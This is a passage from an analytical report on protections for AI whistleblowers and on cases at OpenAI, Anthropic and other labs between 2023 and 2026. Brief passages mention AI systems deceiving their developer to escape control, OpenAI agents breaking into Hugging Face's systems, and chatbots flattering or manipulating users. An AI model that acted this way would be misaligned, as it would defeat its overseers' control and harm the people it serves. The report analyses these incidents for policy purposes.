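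California tried to fill part of the gap with SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, had recommended, in general terms, clear whistleblower protections to make AI companies more open. SB 53's protection is narrow, covering only employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had reduced the number of people who qualified and weakened other safeguards.

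To be protected, a covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk". This means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people (100 in an earlier draft), or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come from the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

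The chatbot that stirs up users' fears to win support for a new tax would meet none of these conditions. Its effects would be spread over millions of small incidents, and a changed opinion is neither an injury nor damage to property. SB 53 might help an engineer if the system had also deceived its developer to escape control, or if the company had lied publicly about how it managed catastrophic risks. The law would also help if the AI talked people out of their savings in a way that amounted to theft and a single incident caused enormous losses.

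Section 1102.5 could therefore be more useful to her than the law written for AI, even though it requires a breach of the law. Federal and state laws already prohibit many deceptive business practices. If a chatbot tricked customers into buying insurance they didn't need, she could report that without showing that anyone had died, even if she didn't work on safety. Political persuasion is harder to fit into consumer law because the user hasn't bought anything.

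SB 53 makes reporting easier for the employees it covers. Large developers must run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Employees can also report to the state attorney general or a federal authority. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that her report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated her the same way without the report. She can recover her legal fees if she wins.

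Reporting anonymously inside a company offers an employee less protection when only six people have seen the test results, because managers may guess who she is. Going straight to the attorney general avoids that problem, but she still has to decide whether to take documents with her.

The law can discourage whistleblowers from bringing good evidence. As LawAI explains, a federal statute protects people who disclose trade secrets to the government only if they do so in confidence and to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who takes internal test records to an official to warn about a legal product may not be protected. In the inequality, the records raise D, but they also raise K because her employer can sue her over them. Reporting only a hunch would be safer, but officials could ignore it much more easily.

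Some other states require less of whistleblowers. Illinois protects employees who believe in good faith that their employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees or to public health or safety, even if the activity is legal. New York has a similar standard. A Utah bill would have gone further for AI staff by giving whistleblowers a right to sue, but it died in the state Senate after a White House letter called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

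### Bills before Congress

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would set a standard close to that of Illinois. It would protect people who report breaches of federal law, security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal an AI model, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security. The protection would apply to reports made inside the company or to appropriate officials, but probably not to disclosures to journalists or campaign groups (Bullock and Arnold, 2025, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*).

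Whether manipulation is such a danger would depend on what it did to people. If a system fed users' delusions until some of them harmed themselves, there would be a good case that it threatened public health. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) cites chatbots that encourage delusions as an example of why the sector needs whistleblowers. A system that quietly moved voters toward its maker's preferred candidate would be a harder case. It might threaten national security if a foreign government were behind it, but courts might be reluctant to extend that term to an American company influencing voters through its own product.

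The bill would not pay rewards, and it would mainly protect whistleblowers after they have spoken. Employers could not enforce contracts in which staff had signed away their rights under the law. But *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that an unenforceable confidentiality agreement can still silence people who don't know it is unenforceable. It recommends that Congress copy an SEC rule that lets the regulator penalise a company just for imposing such an agreement. The SEC used that rule to impose an $18 million penalty in one case, though Debevoise reports that the agency has since made the rule less of a priority.

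Shares are a further difficulty because many AI companies are private, and their employees often can't sell until the company arranges a sale. Sayidali and colleagues say it is unclear whether the bill would treat taking back shares as unlawful retaliation, and they propose a sentence to settle the matter. Koch runs an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, so this list of gaps comes from an advocate, but it fits the model well. Even a perfect ban on retaliation would not help an engineer whose shares lost their value because her disclosure ruined the company's business, since that loss would not be retaliation.

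The bills also leave out unpaid outside testers, according to the same article. A university researcher who finds that a model is manipulating people may depend on access that the company can withdraw. Outsiders profit less from the company than employees do, so they should need less persuading to speak out, but these bills would protect them less. Accounts differ on whether the original bill covered independent contractors. Legal 500 says it did, while Sayidali and colleagues treat their inclusion as an improvement in a later version.

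That later version is an amendment that Senator Chuck Grassley, the bill's sponsor, and Senator Chris Coons proposed to the annual defence bill in June 2026. The original had made little progress since the Senate referred it to a committee in May 2025. Grassley tried to pass it in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, a shortcut that one senator can block, and it was still pending on 5 November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will control both chambers from January. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, and its supporters must reintroduce it. The change of majority needn't hurt this one, since it had sponsors from both parties.

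Another proposal could reduce the range of breaches that Californian engineers are protected for reporting. The Great American AI Act, a draft released in June 2026, contained its own whistleblower protections and a three-year limit on state laws about how companies build AI. Its drafters then split it into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 of these had passed the House Science Committee but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules went into another bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. California's SB 53 protects employees who report breaches of such duties. If Congress removed the duties, employees would have fewer breaches to report, even if California's ban on retaliation remained. A November summary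 from one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors suggests that states could keep more protective laws, so the effect on California is uncertain.

### Europe bans some manipulation

The European Union's AI Act bans systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if the system seriously impairs their ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. The choice must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The ban applies whether or not the distortion was intended, so an engineer wouldn't have to prove intent. It covers firms that use a system as well as those that build it, so an insurer's employee could report a manipulative chatbot that the insurer had rented from another company.

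Since August 2026, the EU's general rules on whistleblowers have covered breaches of the AI Act. They protect contractors, job applicants, shareholders and volunteers as well as employees. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true, and an employer that later punishes them has to show that the punishment had nothing to do with the report. Member states can decide whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports, but the EU's AI Office has run its own anonymous channel since November 2025.

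European law also protects some people who go to the press. They qualify if an authority they reported to has taken no suitable action within three to six months, or if they reasonably believe that the danger to the public is imminent or that the authorities are unlikely to deal with it properly. This could matter a lot if a regulator depended on the AI it was supposed to supervise. Bence Szabó, the Hungarian police captain, went to the press because he didn't trust any authority to take him seriously. A Californian engineer in his position would have little protection under SB 53 or the federal bill.

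The requirement of significant harm leaves a gap, however. A chatbot that frightened a pensioner into a ruinous investment would clearly harm him, but one that played on his fears to win his support for a tax might leave him no worse off, or even better off. The second case would still be manipulation as defined here, but it might be legal in Europe. A whistleblower who reasonably believed it was illegal would be protected, but the authority could close the case.

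The EU's voluntary code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models comes closer to addressing this problem. It treats harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers as one of four risks that companies must assess, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Their employees can compare what the company does in private with what it has publicly promised, though breaking a voluntary code does not automatically break the law.

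These protections depend on where the employee works. An engineer in San Francisco could send documents to the AI Office in Brussels, but European employment protection would probably do little for her if her Californian employer dismissed her. She would have to rely on American law to protect her job, but she would be reporting a breach of European law, and section 1102.5 covers breaches of federal, state and local rules.

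| | Pays? | Anonymous reports? | Protects warnings about legal dangers? | Covers manipulation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC programme | Yes | Yes, through a lawyer | No | Only if the company misled investors |
| California, section 1102.5 | No | No special channel | No | If it breaks another law |
| California, SB 53 | No | Yes, inside large developers | Only if catastrophic | Rarely |
| Federal bill (pending) | No | No special channel | Yes, if substantial and specific | If it endangers health, safety or security |
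| EU | No | Yes, to the AI Office | Rarely | Yes, if significant harm is likely |

### Could these laws pay?

Beri and Baker recommend that governments pay AI whistleblowers a share of the resulting fines, perhaps more than the SEC's 10 to 30%, because an engineer may be giving up an unusually lucrative career. They add that the reward must stay below the fine, because otherwise a company and a whistleblower could arrange a violation and split the profit.

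A reward paid as a share of the fine would be small under SB 53, which caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Even 30% of the maximum would be only $300,000. The engineer in the earlier example, with D = 0.4 and no legal protection, needed a little more than 1.25 years' pay before she would speak. If she earns $500,000 a year, the reward is worth 0.6 years' pay, about half of what she needs. A reward that small might also discourage people who already think the misconduct is seriously wrong, as small rewards did in Feldman and Lobel's survey.

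Europe's fines are much larger. A company that breaks the ban on manipulation can owe up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €700 million on a turnover of €10 billion. A reward of a tenth of that fine would be €70 million, more than almost any engineer's shares are worth. Under the present rules, an engineer who reported the violation would receive no share of the fine.

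## Letters, resignations and dismissals at AI companies, 2023 to 2026

AI staff made many of their best-known choices about speaking out before California's protections for AI whistleblowers took effect in January 2026. Those choices are useful evidence because the people who made them often had a lot of money at stake. But the evidence is limited, because most of it comes from one company, OpenAI, and most of it concerns the fear that AI will escape human control, not the fear that it will manipulate people.

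### The staff who threatened to leave OpenAI

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because the directors believed he had misled them. By the following Tuesday, at least 725 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit if he did not return, according to Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023). The company took him back that night, and three of the directors who had removed him left the board.

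Withdrawing labour can be a powerful tactic at an AI company when nearly all employees take part. Fortune (2023) concluded that OpenAI could not withstand such an exodus. But the OpenAI employees disclosed nothing, and they were defending the company's management. Many also had a financial stake in the result.

Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from employees at a valuation of $86 billion for OpenAI. The Information reported that the investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and conceivably more. If current employees had sold the full $1 billion, they would have received an average of about $1.3 million each, but other shareholders could sell too.

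The sale seems to have depended on Altman. An earlier article in Fortune (2023) described it as almost certain to fail without him. By the Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell expected either no sale or a lower price, according to The Loadstar, which cited The Information. Thrive went ahead only on the assumption that it could bring Altman back, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. The deal resumed once he returned.

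Microsoft had offered to hire all of OpenAI's staff, but few wanted to go. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), drawing on Business Insider's reporting, cites the likely financial loss and Microsoft's bureaucratic culture as reasons. So the signatories' threat to leave was partly a bluff, and it protected their own financial interests.

Signatories may also have had reasons other than money. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes how the board failed to persuade executives and employees that Altman should go, and someone who had heard no good reason for the dismissal might have signed without owning any shares. Carter (2023) reported that some signatories held work visas they could lose by quitting, and took this as a sign of their loyalty to Altman. Fortune's writer understood that a venture capital firm had helped to draft the letter.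 Threatening to quit was also fairly safe for most signatories, because Microsoft's offer stood and the head of Salesforce had promised to match the pay of anyone who left.

Money and loyalty both gave employees a reason to sign, so the figures don't show how much each mattered. Comparing signing rates between employees with few shares and those with many would help, but only about 45 people didn't sign, which is too few for a useful comparison.

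The people who did not sign may be more informative. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* names four who appear not to have signed: Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on how to control future superhuman AI, and the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner, Cullen O'Keefe and Daniel Kokotajlo. Leike did not support the board, since he called on it to resign. By mid-May 2024, Aschenbrenner had been dismissed and the other three had resigned. Hirschman had warned that such departures weaken protest from within.

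Leike's resignation also shows that the commitment problem can arise in a company that pays its staff reliably. OpenAI had promised his team 20% of its computing power. He complained that the team had struggled to get what it needed and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He could put up with this or leave, and when he left, OpenAI dissolved the team.

### Shares in exchange for silence

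In the spring of 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an exit agreement that barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. If they refused, they risked losing shares that had already vested. Gizmodo reported that some had only a week to decide. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper's report for Vox that even admitting the agreement existed would breach it.

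The ban on mentioning the agreement may have done more harm than the ban on criticism, because it hid people's doubts from one another, as in Kuran's account of 1989. Former employees couldn't find out how many others had signed reluctantly, and current employees didn't know they would be asked to sign when they left.

Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left in April 2024. His refusal put at risk shares worth about $2 million, according to TIME, which made up roughly 85% of his family's net worth. He had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AI of human-level ability, and he wanted to remain free to criticise it. He had nothing specific he planned to reveal, and he was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining.

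His refusal exposed the agreements, and Piper's reporting made the terms public. Altman apologised, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would, and that he hadn't known about the clause. The leaked papers made it harder to believe that he hadn't known. Gizmodo reported that he and other executives had signed some of the provisions. Business Insider described incorporation papers he had signed in April 2023, which gave the company that handled staff shares sweeping power over them.

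Within about a week of the first reports, OpenAI began releasing most former employees from their promise of silence and said it would drop the clause from its standard exit papers. If Altman's assurance holds, Kokotajlo never lost the money. But he could not have known that when he refused to sign, and those who signed out of fear kept quiet because of a threat the company says it would not have carried out.

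It is unclear how many people signed. AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, cites a LessWrong forum post that puts the number at more than 500, of whom only five had publicly confirmed their release. The number released is probably much higher, since few people have a reason to announce it.

The agreements also make the departures of that period hard to interpret. Transformer counted eight people known for their concern about safety who had recently left OpenAI. The company had reportedly dismissed two of them for leaking, and of the other six, the article quotes only Leike and Kokotajlo giving safety as their reason. The rest may have left for ordinary reasons, or they may have had a great deal to say but kept quiet with $2 million at stake. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of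 AI had left by that August.

### Thirteen names, six of them missing

In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on 4 June 2024, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that bar criticism about risks, support open criticism, and set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies not to punish people who went public with confidential information after other routes had failed. In return, the signatories accepted that employees should try an adequate internal process first and should protect trade secrets.

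The list of 13 signatories is better evidence of what people risk by defecting than the demands are. Six of the eight who had already left their companies gave their names. Of the five still employed, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed openly. All four current OpenAI employees stayed anonymous, even though the company had just promised to stop silencing people who left. This pattern is consistent with those who had the most left to lose being the most careful, but 13 people are too few for a firm conclusion.

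Anonymous insiders also complained to the SEC, alleging that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting to the authorities and from collecting rewards for doing so. The press reported the complaint in July 2024 (ABC News, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*). OpenAI denied ever trying to stop anyone from going to a regulator. That August, Senator Grassley, who later sponsored the federal whistleblower bill, wrote to Altman asking for the revised agreements, records of every employee request to disclose information to federal authorities, and the outcome of any SEC investigation (Grassley, 2024).

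This complaint shows how insiders can turn a vague worry into something they can report. They could report OpenAI's contracts to the SEC, because these were in writing and arguably broke an existing rule, but they couldn't report it for building dangerous AI, which was legal. An engineer who suspects manipulation might also have to look for a documented, arguable breach of an existing rule to report instead.

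### Whether staff trust the reporting channels

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024 and that Anthropic was preparing to publish its own at the end of 2025. The article points to weaknesses in OpenAI's policy. Reports go through the company's legal team, which would also have to defend the company if a report led to a lawsuit. Most staff have no fixed term of employment, so dismissal could cost them large expected payouts.

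Evidence about what employees think of these channels is poor. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a report commissioned by the US government in early 2024 that found significant safety concerns among workers at leading AI companies, but this does not show that they would be willing to report those concerns. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, draws on interviews with current and former insiders. Many didn't know, understand or trust their company's system, and some expected a report to achieve nothing or to make their working lives harder. One said of the procedures that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly".

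People who agree to talk to such a campaign are probably more distrustful than their colleagues, so these interviews can't show how common distrust is. A larger survey may be less biased in this way. In 2026 AIWI and Coventry University were running an anonymous survey at six companies. It asks what stops people from speaking up, and includes trivia questions that only a real employee should be able to answer. But the people who most fear exposure may not trust the survey either.

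People considering defection would have some reason for caution. The anonymous disclosures that AIWI collected include a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents. The team compared news stories based on leaks with this material to work out which employees had seen the information. An AI was therefore already helping its maker find leakers, although at human direction.

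The tool makes anonymous disclosure harder to justify. In the earlier example, an engineer with a 50% chance of exposure needed her disclosure to raise the chance of stopping the system by 25 percentage points. If the tool raised her chance of exposure to 80%, her disclosure would have to raise that chance by 40 points. Believing that such a tool existed would deter her just as much, whether or not it worked.

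Staff still leaked, and AIWI counted 16 anonymous cases between March 2025 and February 2026, six about OpenAI and five about xAI. In one, more than 30 current and former workers who labelled data for xAI reported that its chatbot, Grok, had produced child sexual abuse material at users' request. The inequality suggests that data labellers might speak more readily than researchers, since they presumably had far fewer shares to lose. But the material was also shocking and obviously illegal, which would have made the decision to speak easier at any level of pay.

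### A letter that two employers endorsed

The largest protest by AI staff, by far, came in late July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow the automation of AI research. By the autumn, the letter had 1,386 signatories.

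Signing it carried very little risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, reported Anthropic's public support on the day of the launch. OpenAI endorsed the idea too. No signatory disclosed anything secret, and employees of Anthropic or OpenAI who signed were agreeing with their management.

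The letter's wording also made it easier to sign. The blogger thezvi, who strongly supports the letter, notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it calls for preparations that would make a slowdown possible later, and takes no position on whether one is needed now. Someone who wanted to stop tomorrow and someone who thought the danger was remote could both sign it, so the letter is weak evidence that anyone would defect.

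Participation was modest given how easy it was to sign. The blog quotes a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the first evening's signatures with the number of people LinkedIn listed at each company.

| Company | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

LinkedIn's totals are rough and probably include many people whose work has little to do with developing AI. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher who signed, guessed that the later total was 8 to 10% of all employees at the leading companies. xAI was notably absent. thezvi adds that the organisers seem to have focused on senior people, who signed at a much higher rate than 4%.

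In November 2023, about 94% of OpenAI's staff signed a letter that protected their shares. A July 2026 letter about the dangers of the technology drew signatures from about 3% on its first day. The comparison is unfair because the earlier letter concerned a crisis in everyone's workplace, the company had since grown more than tenfold, and the later count kept rising. Even so, a gap this large suggests that AI staff act together far more readily when doing so serves both their income and their loyalties.

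The letter may still have made later defections more likely. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works for a rival, wrote that he signed partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. This matters in a threshold model because an engineer at Anthropic who had assumed she was nearly alone could now find several hundred colleagues on a public list.

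She would learn from the list only that these people were willing to sign a statement their employer liked. She couldn't tell how many would back a colleague who had published test records against the employer's wishes, and a person's threshold for that could be a hundred times higher. A company could also use such a list to identify worried staff, but this one would be a poor guide because the management is on it.

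### Resigning in public

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. After about three years at OpenAI, he had moved to Anthropic that summer because of its reputation for safety. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". The posts drew nearly 76 million views within hours, according to the International Business Times article *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*.

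Coxon gave up a job that many people would envy, but he had not been at Anthropic long enough to build up much of a stake. Any OpenAI shares he still held were probably worth more, and his posts also criticised OpenAI.

Coxon published no documents. The closest he came to revealing a secret was claiming that executives and senior researchers try to sound sensible in public while expressing much greater fear in private. Colleagues then confirmed much of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on aligning AI with human intentions, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* also quotes his view that the risk from present models is low. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that more senior staff tend to be more concerned.

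These replies corroborated Coxon's account, but they also show how little he had disclosed. Two of Anthropic's lead researchers could say much the same thing publicly and keep their jobs, so the company was evidently not trying to hide it. Coxon resigned and protested publicly, but this was only marginally defection.

Members of Congress reacted quickly. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the posts "highly concerning", and Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, cited them as a reason to pass a bill on shutting down dangerous AI. It's harder to find anything that changed because of Coxon. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced their bill to ban superintelligent AI the week before Coxon resigned. Anthropic responded by repeating its July statement that the industry should work together on how fast it releases powerful models.

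Coxon also explained in his posts why he thought others stay. At OpenAI, he wrote, many people hadn't really absorbed what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he wrote, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. This belief lowers D, because an engineer who expects a rival to build the same thing next year sees little point in stopping her own company. In *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns*, Huo describes the same difficulty among companies and countries, none of which will slow down unless the others do.

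A manipulative AI might be easier to act against in this respect. If only one company's chatbot was steering its users, an engineer who exposed it could end most of the harm. But if every company had learned that flattering users was profitable, the engineer would be in the same position as Coxon.

Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards team at Anthropic, also resigned in February of that year, with a letter that Futurism found short on specifics. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in June over a Pentagon contract that lacked restrictions on autonomous weapons. At least half of xAI's 12 co-founders had left by February, including two in one week that month who said nothing about safety. A count of departures would combine all of these cases, regardless of why people left.

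### Three dismissals and two accounts of them

Around early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of AI systems, during an outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), the company said its investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It told NPR that they had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with outside evaluators (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). OpenAI has not said publicly what the information was.

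Korbak said the reason managers gave him was the way he communicated with METR, which was his job, and that nobody had put anything in writing. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning. Balesni said managers had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang said the reason she was given was that she had opened an executive's email. She said she had once had access for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

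*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, later reported that OpenAI suspected the three of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal. A week later OpenAI called all three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

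People who are leaking designs would use disappearing messages, but so would people who worry about their employer reading private conversations. An outsider can't tell which account is right without the evidence that OpenAI says it has. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, makes the broader complaint that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

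Some evidence suggests that OpenAI tolerated criticism. Balesni wrote publicly, while still working there, that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy to be allowed to say so. thezvi quotes both posts. According to OpenAI, it punished people for how they handled information, not for their opinions.

Someone trying to expose a manipulative AI would need to show outsiders test results and messages that her employer can call sensitive. In a similar case in 2024, OpenAI reportedly dismissed Aschenbrenner for leaking, but he says the real cause was that he took security concerns to the board.

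The dismissals can discourage others even if they were justified, because colleagues respond to the punishment they expect. They now know that three people who worked with outside evaluators lost their jobs for reasons nobody has fully explained. In their letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three said their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and asked the company to set out how staff may work with outside groups. The three are not neutral, but several former employees responded publicly in much the same way.

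OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations, including that it keep its promise to admit outside safety assessors. It has since reported a trial in which researchers from two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, worked inside the company, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some findings. Anthropic agreed to give METR staff access similar to an employee's, except to a few categories such as model designs. So the dismissed researchers' fear that OpenAI would use their firing to shut out evaluators had not come true by then.

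### Leaving is easier when rivals are hiring

Researchers who fall out with one AI company can often join another. Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024, then moved in February 2025 to Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief. Lilian Weng, who had led safety work at OpenAI, also went there, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Leike now works at Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded after an earlier dispute. Coxon also moved to Anthropic after he grew unhappy at OpenAI.

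If a rival matches an engineer's pay in full, only retaliation deters her from disclosing. With the earlier figures, she would disclose if doing so raised the chance of stopping the system by more than 20 percentage points.

But a rival's offer may depend on how she leaves. Suppose a competitor would hire someone who left quietly but avoid someone who had published her last employer's records, and that this difference is worth another year's pay to her. She would then need 40 points, because staying quiet would protect the new job and spare her the retaliation. A strong job market reduces what she loses by resigning, but may make disclosure look like a greater sacrifice by comparison.

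The experience of known whistleblowers gives this mixed support. AIWI examined six named whistleblowers from AI and other technology companies. Three later founded organisations that try to hold AI companies to account. One still works for the company he reported. Lukasz Krupski, who raised safety concerns at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 but remains unemployed. In all six cases the company changed something afterwards. However, AIWI chose these six from more than 70 it had reviewed, and whistleblowers whose reports achieve nothing are less likely to become well known.

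A critic who moves to a rival also has new profits to protect. Amodei, Schulman and Leike all left OpenAI and signed the 2026 letter, two of them as leaders of rival companies. Their departures didn't slow the race they were worried about and may have added competitors to it.

Not everyone can leave for a rival company. An engineer on a work visa may have to find a new sponsor quickly, and the job offers of November 2023 went to staff at the most admired company in the field. If investment in AI fell sharply, rivals would stop hiring and engineers would have much more to lose by leaving.

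### The few cases about manipulation

Only one prominent resignation at an AI company was mainly about manipulation. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had spent two years at OpenAI working on how to build and price its models, left on 9 February 2026, the week the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She explained her departure two days later in an essay for the New York Times, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reported it the same day.

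Hitzig accepted advertising in principle, because AI is expensive and ads can pay for free access, but she worried that the ads would draw on what people had told ChatGPT. They had told it about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had no hidden agenda. In the essay, which DT Next reprinted, she argued that advertising built on this record could manipulate users "in ways we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent". An advertiser that used a lonely man's confessions to choose when to sell him something would come close to manipulation as defined earlier.

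She expected OpenAI to follow its own rules at first, with clearly labelled ads that had no influence on the chatbot's answers, but feared that revenue would gradually weaken those rules, as she thought it had at Facebook. She cited reports that OpenAI was already training its model to increase daily use, probably by making it more flattering. Her essay was a protest that disclosed nothing new, since all of this was either a forecast or already public. She also had a fellowship at Harvard to go to, outside the industry.

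Hitzig left before there was any manipulation to prove, so she wasn't implicated in any, but her case was weaker because it rested on a forecast. An engineer who stayed for two more years might see whether that forecast came true, but would by then own more shares and might have helped build the system.

In other cases, manipulation is mostly a minor concern. *A Right to Warn* mentions it once, in a list of risks. Frances Haugen's disclosures about Facebook come closer, because her internal documents showed that the company knew its products did harm, and those products chose what billions of people saw. An internal Meta document that became public in 2025 had permitted the company's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Forty-four state attorneys general then wrote to AI companies, so insiders' documents can have an effect when the harm is easy to recognise. But the six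 patterns that AIWI lists in its anonymous cases include cuts to safety work and failures to protect children, and do not include manipulation of users.

In none of these episodes did an employee publish test records showing that a chatbot had changed adults' opinions by means those adults would have rejected. There may have been little such influence to find, or the people who could have found it may not have been looking. Some may also have found it but stayed at their companies so they could sell shares in the next share sale.

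## What officials and firms gain from AI and lose by leaving it

An engineer may be able to prove that an AI is manipulating people, but the agencies and companies that use it can switch it off or buy from another supplier. Studies of whistleblowers provide little evidence about these organisations, because the studies follow individuals, and an organisation that drops a supplier usually does so for commercial or political reasons. An organisation's losses from leaving would depend on who controls the things it needs every day.

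### Business owners and their banks

In many African countries, an opposition leader needs a lot of money to build a coalition. The ruler can use state funds to win over politicians from other ethnic groups, and a challenger who wants their support has to find private backers. The richest potential backers are business owners, but where the government controlled banking, an owner who paid for an opposition campaign could lose access to loans.

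Arriola's *Capital and Opposition in Africa* (2013) argues that financial reform changed this by letting businesses give to more than one side without fear of reprisal. He tested this on African elections for chief executive between 1990 and 2005. According to his summary in Good Authority's *Financing Africa's democratic opposition*, the number of commercial banks and the credit available to private firms predicted opposition coalitions more consistently than electoral rules, the quality of democracy or ethnic divisions. In Kenya, for example, business owners helped finance the coalition that won the 2002 election.

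A single cause, such as a debt crisis, may have made governments lose control of both banks and politics. Arriola's history of the banks reduces this worry but doesn't remove it. He traces the differences between countries to their founding presidents. Presidents whose own ethnic group did not export cash crops had reason to fear that wealth in other groups would fund their opponents, so the pattern was partly set decades before the elections he studied.

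An insurer that rents its chatbot from an AI developer is in a similar position to the business owner. If only one developer can supply what it needs, the insurer could lose access by complaining publicly, so K in the inequality is high. If three large developers can supply it, K should be much lower, though not as low as the number of suppliers suggests. A loan from one bank is as good as a loan from another, but a company that changes its AI model may have to rewrite its instructions, repeat its safety tests and retrain its staff.

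Even if the insurer did switch, its money would go to another AI company, whereas Arriola's business owners paid for the ruler's opponents.

### The cigarette maker that broke ranks

Firms sometimes expose their own industry. In March 1996 Liggett, the smallest of the major American cigarette makers, settled with five states that were suing to recover the cost of treating sick smokers, and with smokers who had brought a class action. No large tobacco company had settled such lawsuits before.

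Liggett was running out of money. According to PBS, its owner, Bennett LeBow, calculated that losing to any one of the five states would bankrupt it. The settlement cost Liggett $5 million over ten years and at most 7.5% of its pre-tax profits for up to 25 years.

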